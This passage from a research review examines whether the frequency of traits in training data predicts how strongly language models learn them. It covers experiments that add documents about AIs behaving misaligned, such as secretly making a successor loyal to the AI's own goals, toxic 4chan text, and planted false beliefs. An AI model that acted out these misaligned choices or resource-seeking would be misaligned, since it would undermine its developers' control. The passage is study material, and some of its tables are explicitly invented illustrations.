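Other results suggest that neither the number of examples nor their share of the data is enough. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that adding ordinary examples to a fixed amount of fine-tuning data can strengthen that data's effect. Chan, Huang and Elazar (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, found that small models learned comparisons faster when the things being compared were equally common than when a few were very common and most were rare, as in natural text. Researchers should therefore publish both the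 number and the share, and say how unevenly the examples are spread across sources.

### A common scale for facts and traits

How learning is measured can distort a comparison as much as how frequency is measured. A model almost never gives the right answer to a factual question by luck, whereas a trait usually has a substantial starting rate and no right answer. For example, a tenfold increase in exposure might raise recall of a set of facts from 1% to 30%, and raise the rate at which a model gives way from 50% to 65%.

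| Scale | Facts | Deference | Apparent conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points gained | 29 | 15 | Facts are twice as learnable |
| Share of the possible gain | 29% | 30% | They are equally learnable |
| Change in log odds | 3.7 | 0.6 | Facts are six times as learnable |

None of these scales is wrong, so researchers should choose one before they see the results and check whether the others agree.

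A more principled scale might measure information. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define the complexity of a task as the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on it. If the program can use a trained model, it only has to supply what the model lacks. The reduction in length that the model makes possible is the amount of information the model holds about the task:

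information in the model = complexity without the model − complexity with it

In principle, this puts facts and traits on the same scale. Nobody can calculate the shortest program exactly, so the researchers looked for short ones built from compressed training examples, small weight changes, or prompts. For some tasks, a 151-kilobyte program was enough for a large model to perform strongly. Reaching the best performance typically took megabytes or gigabytes with a model that had only been pretrained, and far less after post-training.

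The measure was tested on mathematics, translation and instruction-following, so it's unclear how well it would work for traits. Applying it to deference would require deciding what rate of deference is equivalent to 90% accuracy on a set of facts. A one-sentence prompt can also make many assistants defer, so the measure might rate most traits as very simple, regardless of how much the model had learned about them from its training data.

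### A protocol for comparing frequency with learnability

A comparison that guards against these problems would have six steps:

1. Choose the traits, the measure of learning and its scale before counting anything. Decide whether frequency means a number, a share or an opportunity rate.
2. Measure each trait with at least three instruments that are likely to fail in different ways, such as a phrase list, a classifier and activation scores. Measure some facts with equally loose instruments.
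3. Have people label a sample of flagged and unflagged passages for every trait, without telling them how well the model learned it.
4. Use the labels to correct each frequency, and give a range for both the frequency and the learning score.
5. Estimate the relationship with a method that allows for errors in the frequencies.
6. Repeat the analysis with each instrument, and with each trait left out in turn.

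The labelled sample doesn't need to be enormous. If a random sample contains 20 real examples of a trait, the standard error of its log frequency is about 0.43 / √20, or 0.1. If the true log frequencies have a standard deviation of 1, this error would flatten the slope by only 1%. Finding 20 examples of a trait that appears in one passage in 1,000 takes about 20,000 labels on random passages, or fewer if researchers oversample passages where the trait is likely. Labellers' mistakes would add to the error.

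The number of traits is a tighter limit. With 12 traits, a correlation has to be beyond about ±0.58 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so a true correlation of 0.6 would just pass. But random error multiplies the correlation by the square root of the attenuation factor. With a factor of 0.67, the researchers would typically see about 0.49, and they would need 17 traits for that to be significant. Labelling more text for the same 12 traits can at best bring the correlation back to 0.6.

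For the fifth step, researchers can use several methods that combine machine labels with a smaller set of human ones. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) adds that keeping the LLM annotator's probabilities can make the estimates more precise, since a yes-or-no label discards information. If human labels are scarce, *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* offers a way to correct a regression using three or more imperfect measurements of the same variable. That is another reason to use three instruments, as long as they don't all miss the same cases.

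The last step may be the most informative. Suppose that the three instruments give these results for the same traits:

| Instrument | Gain in learning score per tenfold increase in frequency | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase lists | 6 points | 1 to 11 |
| Classifier | 7 points | 2 to 12 |
| Activation scores | −1 point | −7 to 5 |

The labelled passages give the researchers a fair way to decide whether to drop the third slope. If the activation scores are unrelated to the labels, the researchers have a good reason to drop them, whatever slope they give. If the scores match the labels as well as the other two instruments do, the researchers should publish all three slopes and say that the relationship depends on how they measured frequency.

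## What do experiments that set the frequency deliberately show?

Researchers can set a trait's frequency themselves instead of estimating its natural frequency. They add a known amount of text to a corpus or remove some, train a model on each version, and compare how the models behave. If the versions differ only in that text, it must have caused any difference in behavior too large to be chance. In the experiments so far, the same amount of text has had very different effects depending on its content, when in training the model processed it, and how the researchers tested the result.

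Researchers can control a trait's frequency better by adding text than by removing it. To remove text that expresses the trait, they need a detector to find it, so they know how much the frequency changed only as well as they know the detector's errors.

### Adding text about aligned and misaligned AIs

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of mid-training data. One model had ordinary data. Another had data filtered with a blocklist of AI-related terms. The other two had ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents (5 billion tokens in pretraining and 500 million in mid-training) about an AI in a high-stakes situation. The AI behaves badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

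The test has 4,174 questions that put the model in such a situation and offer two actions, one of them misaligned. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it share the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The researchers had generated about 2,800 documents of each kind for each of 2,671 "matched" questions. They generated none for the other 1,503 questions, which came from a textbook.

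The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action, before and after identical fine-tuning and preference training.

| Training data | Matched, before | Unmatched, before | Matched, after | Unmatched, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |

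When the researchers also instructed the post-trained models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates on matched questions were 34%, 28%, 21% and 9%.

The two added sets were the same size, but before post-training, the aligned documents lowered the rate on matched questions by 36 percentage points, while the misaligned ones raised it by only 6. On a log-odds scale, the first change is more than eight times as large as the second. A token count would not have predicted this difference, and neither would a topic search, because both sets are about AIs facing the same choices and the blocklist would probably flag nearly all the documents in both.

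After post-training, the model trained on extra misaligned text made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. If so, more examples of a trait can make a model show it either more or less, depending on the training stage at which researchers test it.

### How large was the dose?

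The effects may have been unequal because the same 1% was a much larger relative increase for one kind of text than for the other. Tice and colleagues did not measure how much text about aligned or misaligned AIs the ordinary data already contained, and the blocklist's 9.30% is too broad a measure to use instead.

Suppose that text about misaligned AIs made up 0.2% of the ordinary data and text about aligned AIs made up 0.002%. Adding 1% would multiply the misaligned share by about 6 and the aligned share by about 500. If learning depends on the logarithm of frequency, as it roughly does for facts, the effective increase would be about three and a half times as large for the aligned text. These shares are invented, but Tice and colleagues describe natural examples of aligned AIs as rare in the documents they labelled. Measuring the natural shares would therefore help explain the result, though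 the experiment didn't need them to show that the text had an effect.

The filtered model is harder to interpret because the filter removed a topic rather than a trait, and the researchers repeated other text to replace what was removed. The drop from 45% to 31% could have happened because the model saw fewer bad examples or because it knew less about AI in general. On personality questionnaires, the filtered model's answers were closer to random, which Tice and colleagues think reflects a poor understanding of how an AI should behave. A useful control would be a model trained with an equal amount of harmless text about AI removed.

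The content of the added text also matters. In another test, the researchers added 5,219 public-domain stories, rewritten to include a kindly AI, to mid-training. The stories totaled 881 million tokens, compared with 500 million for the targeted documents, but reduced misaligned choices much less. There were far fewer of them, since the stories average about 169,000 tokens each and the targeted set contains roughly 700,000 short pieces. Much of each story is plot and scenery, so a better measure of exposure would count only the passages in which the AI does something relevant. The stories were also much less like the test questions.

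Research on implanting false beliefs also suggests that some documents affect a model more than others. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that synthetic documents implant a belief better when they agree with each other and reinforce the claim directly, and that realism matters much less. A thousand forum comments that imply a claim in passing might therefore teach a model less than a hundred that state it plainly.

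### More text, less effect

Tice and colleagues also trained models that received the synthetic documents only late in training, either during mid-training or in a short extra stage after it. The table gives the rates on matched questions.

| Documents added | When | Synthetic tokens (billions) | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AIs | Throughout | 5.5 | 51% | 27% |
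| | Mid-training only | 0.5 | 67% | 45% |
| | After mid-training | 0.5 | 74% | 46% |
| Aligned AIs | Throughout | 5.5 | 9% | 13% |
| | Mid-training only | 0.5 | 6% | 24% |
| | After mid-training | 0.5 | 1% | 15% |

The first two models were trained on the same misaligned documents in mid-training. One had also been trained on 5 billion tokens of them in pretraining, yet it chose the misaligned action 16 points less often. That is the opposite of what total exposure would lead us to expect, and the researchers have no clear explanation. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of the gap could be chance, but the aligned documents also had a larger effect on the untuned models when they came late in training.

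The order changes after post-training, when the model with aligned text throughout has the lowest rate of the three. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (*Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, 2026) used a more tightly controlled design and found a similar advantage for early text. They inserted short first-person comments, based on a written set of values, into about 10% of the documents in a sample of Dolma 3, which increased the number of tokens by only 0.55%. They trained one model on the comments throughout pretraining and another on the same comments only at the end.

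After identical post-training, the model with early comments chose the risky action in moral dilemmas about 19 points less often than the model with late comments. Both models had 3 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens. With 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the gap was only about 4 points, so an experiment on a small model could easily miss an effect of timing. Late comments worked as well as early ones, or slightly better, at making models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

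In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), models using ordinary text generation stayed safest under later fine-tuning if the safety data started after about 20% of pretraining. With SafeBeam, a different generation method, it was best to start at the beginning. Probably no single weight for early or late text would make exposure totals comparable across traits and tests.

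Minder and colleagues also tried writing the comments in the third person, or replacing them with summaries. In these small-scale tests, models trained on either version scored close to an untreated model on questions about the written values. This supports counting first-person expressions separately from descriptions, at least when the aim is to predict how an assistant will behave.

### Does the result hold elsewhere?

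The questions in *Alignment Pretraining* are a narrow test. A model guessing at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so rates of 45% and 51% may partly reflect weak preferences. The questions are also easy for a stronger model. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. Scores on the Big Five personality traits barely differed between the four models, so the documents seem to have affected behavior in AI-safety scenarios more than general personality.

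The large effect on unmatched questions is good evidence that the model did more than memorise answers. But those questions have the same two-option format and cover similar dangers. All the models were the same size, and the standard errors of one or two points reflect variation between prompt wordings, not between training runs.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described a partial replication on a model about the size of o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on about 340 million tokens of the aligned documents, another on the same amount of the misaligned ones, and a third on neither. They then trained all three to reason, without any safety training. On the original questions, the models ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps than in the original study.

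The order mostly disappeared in more realistic tests. On five of seven chat tests, the model trained on aligned documents and the one trained on misaligned documents scored about the same. On a sixth, which tested concern for human well-being, the model trained on misaligned documents did better. Both models scored at least as well as the untreated model on all seven. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about AI alignment may help however the AI in them behaves. In tests where the models acted as agents, such as impossible coding tasks that invite cheating, the averages did not differ significantly.

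This result seriously challenges any claim that the documents change an assistant's general conduct. It is weaker evidence about pretraining, because the documents were added late, in a smaller quantity, and before a different kind of post-training.

### Experiments with more than two doses

Comparing 0% with 1% can't show how the effect changes in between. It might rise steadily, level off after the first 0.1%, or appear only above a threshold, as Gu and colleagues found for facts.

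Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained one-billion-parameter models on C4 with increasing amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 constant and trained each version twice. Before any treatment, the models' average toxicity score on a standard set of prompts rose from 41.4 with no 4chan text to 49.5 with 10%. Here are the scores after two kinds of post-training:

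| Share of 4chan text | After fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.3 | 38.9 |
| 5% | 38.4 | 33.9 |
| 10% | 37.6 | 27.5 |
| 15% | 37.5 | 26.9 |
| 20% | 38.2 | 29.3 |

More toxic text made the untreated model more toxic but made preference training more effective, up to a point. Li and colleagues attribute this to a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which later training can suppress more easily. Steering the models away from toxicity showed the same pattern. The last column falls and then rises, so a score of 29 would fit a 4chan share of either about 8% or 20%, and nobody could infer the frequency in the training data from the finished model's behaviour.

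The doses are the share of text that came from 4chan, not the share that was toxic. Mendu and colleagues classified about 2% of C4 pages as toxic, so even the "clean" version contained some toxic text. If between half and all of the 4chan text is toxic, the version with 5% 4chan text had only about two to three times as much toxic text as the clean one.

The way researchers test a model can also change the shape of the curve. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 answers to medical questions, varying the share of answers that were subtly harmful while keeping the questions and the amount of training the same. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how often the model declined to seek more resources or influence than its task needed.

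| Harmful share | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

The fine-tuned models get steadily worse as the share of harmful data rises if they are tested with reasoning off. With reasoning on, which is the default, the same models seem unaffected until almost all of the data is harmful. Someone who tested only the default setting would therefore report a threshold that isn't in the underlying relationship.

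Kaplan also had every model answer all the questions twice and checked that the two sets of answers gave the same result. For this trait, the 95% range excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, about what chance would produce. With reasoning on, the test could reliably detect only changes of about 3 points or more, so there could be a small effect in the flat part of the curve. These doses are far higher than those in pretraining, where a trait might appear in one passage in a thousand, so the curve may look quite different there.

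### Planting text to test the instruments

Planted text can also test the methods for measuring a corpus, because the researchers know how much they put in. Several projects have already planted text, mostly to study memorisation. *Hubble* (2025) describes models trained with passages repeated up to 256 times. The planted text replaced 0.08% of the tokens in a 100-billion-token corpus and 0.016% in a 500-billion-token one, so researchers can separate the effect of the number of copies from that of their share of the corpus. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open model whose developers planted passages from Project Gutenberg at 1 to 128 repetitions and published the passages.

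Exact copies can test a search engine but not a deference detector. To test a detector, researchers could take real exchanges from forums, emails and fiction in which one person contradicts another, and write two versions of each. In one version the person contradicted gives way, sometimes curtly or without saying so, and in the other they hold firm. Each test corpus would contain the same exchanges and differ only in the share in which someone gives way. Because both versions of an exchange are rewritten, a detector couldn't succeed just by recognising rewritten text.

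The people running each instrument would then estimate the frequency in every corpus without knowing the doses. If *d* is the share of all passages that the researchers switched from holding firm to giving way, then

flagged share = flagged share at zero dose + (sensitivity − false-positive rate) × *d*

because each switched passage is now flagged at the first rate instead of the second. Here are some invented results:

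| Planted share | Phrase list | Classifier | Activation score above a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.100% | 2.00% | 5.00% |
| 0.1% | 0.101% | 2.07% | 5.03% |
| 0.3% | 0.103% | 2.21% | 5.09% |
| 1% | 0.110% | 2.70% | 5.30% |

The slopes are 0.01, 0.7 and 0.3, so the phrase list picks up only 1% of the added deference and the classifier 70%.

The natural frequency of deference remains unknown, however. The classifier flags 2% of passages before any planting. The true figure could be anywhere from zero, if all of these are false positives, to about 2.9% (2% / 0.7), if none are and the classifier is as sensitive to natural deference as to the planted kind. People would still have to label untouched passages to narrow that range. They should also check whether the planted exchanges are easier to recognise than natural ones, because that would make every instrument look more sensitive than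 it is.

Next, the researchers would train a model on each corpus and plot its tendency to give way against both the true doses and each instrument's estimates. The difference between the slopes would measure how much the instrument distorts the relationship. They should test the models before and after post-training, both in open conversation and with fixed options.

Any instrument must at least rank the doses correctly. *Beyond the greenwash* (Northen and Wang, 2026) set a similar requirement for tests of behaviour, using three models trained with increasing intensity to protect living things. A test had to reproduce the known order with a rank correlation of at least 0.90. Two candidate tests scored 0.50 and 0.00. The most heavily trained model was the least robust under pressure. The dose in this study was the strength of the training recipe rather than the amount of text, but the same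 check would work for corpus estimates.

The cost depends mostly on the size of the models. Tice and colleagues estimate that their models cost about $35,000 each, so testing six doses with two runs per dose would cost about $420,000. Li and colleagues' smaller models each took at most 12 hours to train on 16 GPUs. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, twelve such runs would cost less than $6,000, though small models may not show effects that appear in larger ones.

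Researchers could also study several traits at once. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes running many planted-text experiments in a single pretraining run. With six traits and six models, each model could have a different trait at each dose, giving a six-point curve for every trait from six runs. This works best if the traits don't affect each other. Flattery and deference might, so it would be safer to pair each with an unrelated trait, such as a habit of checking arithmetic.
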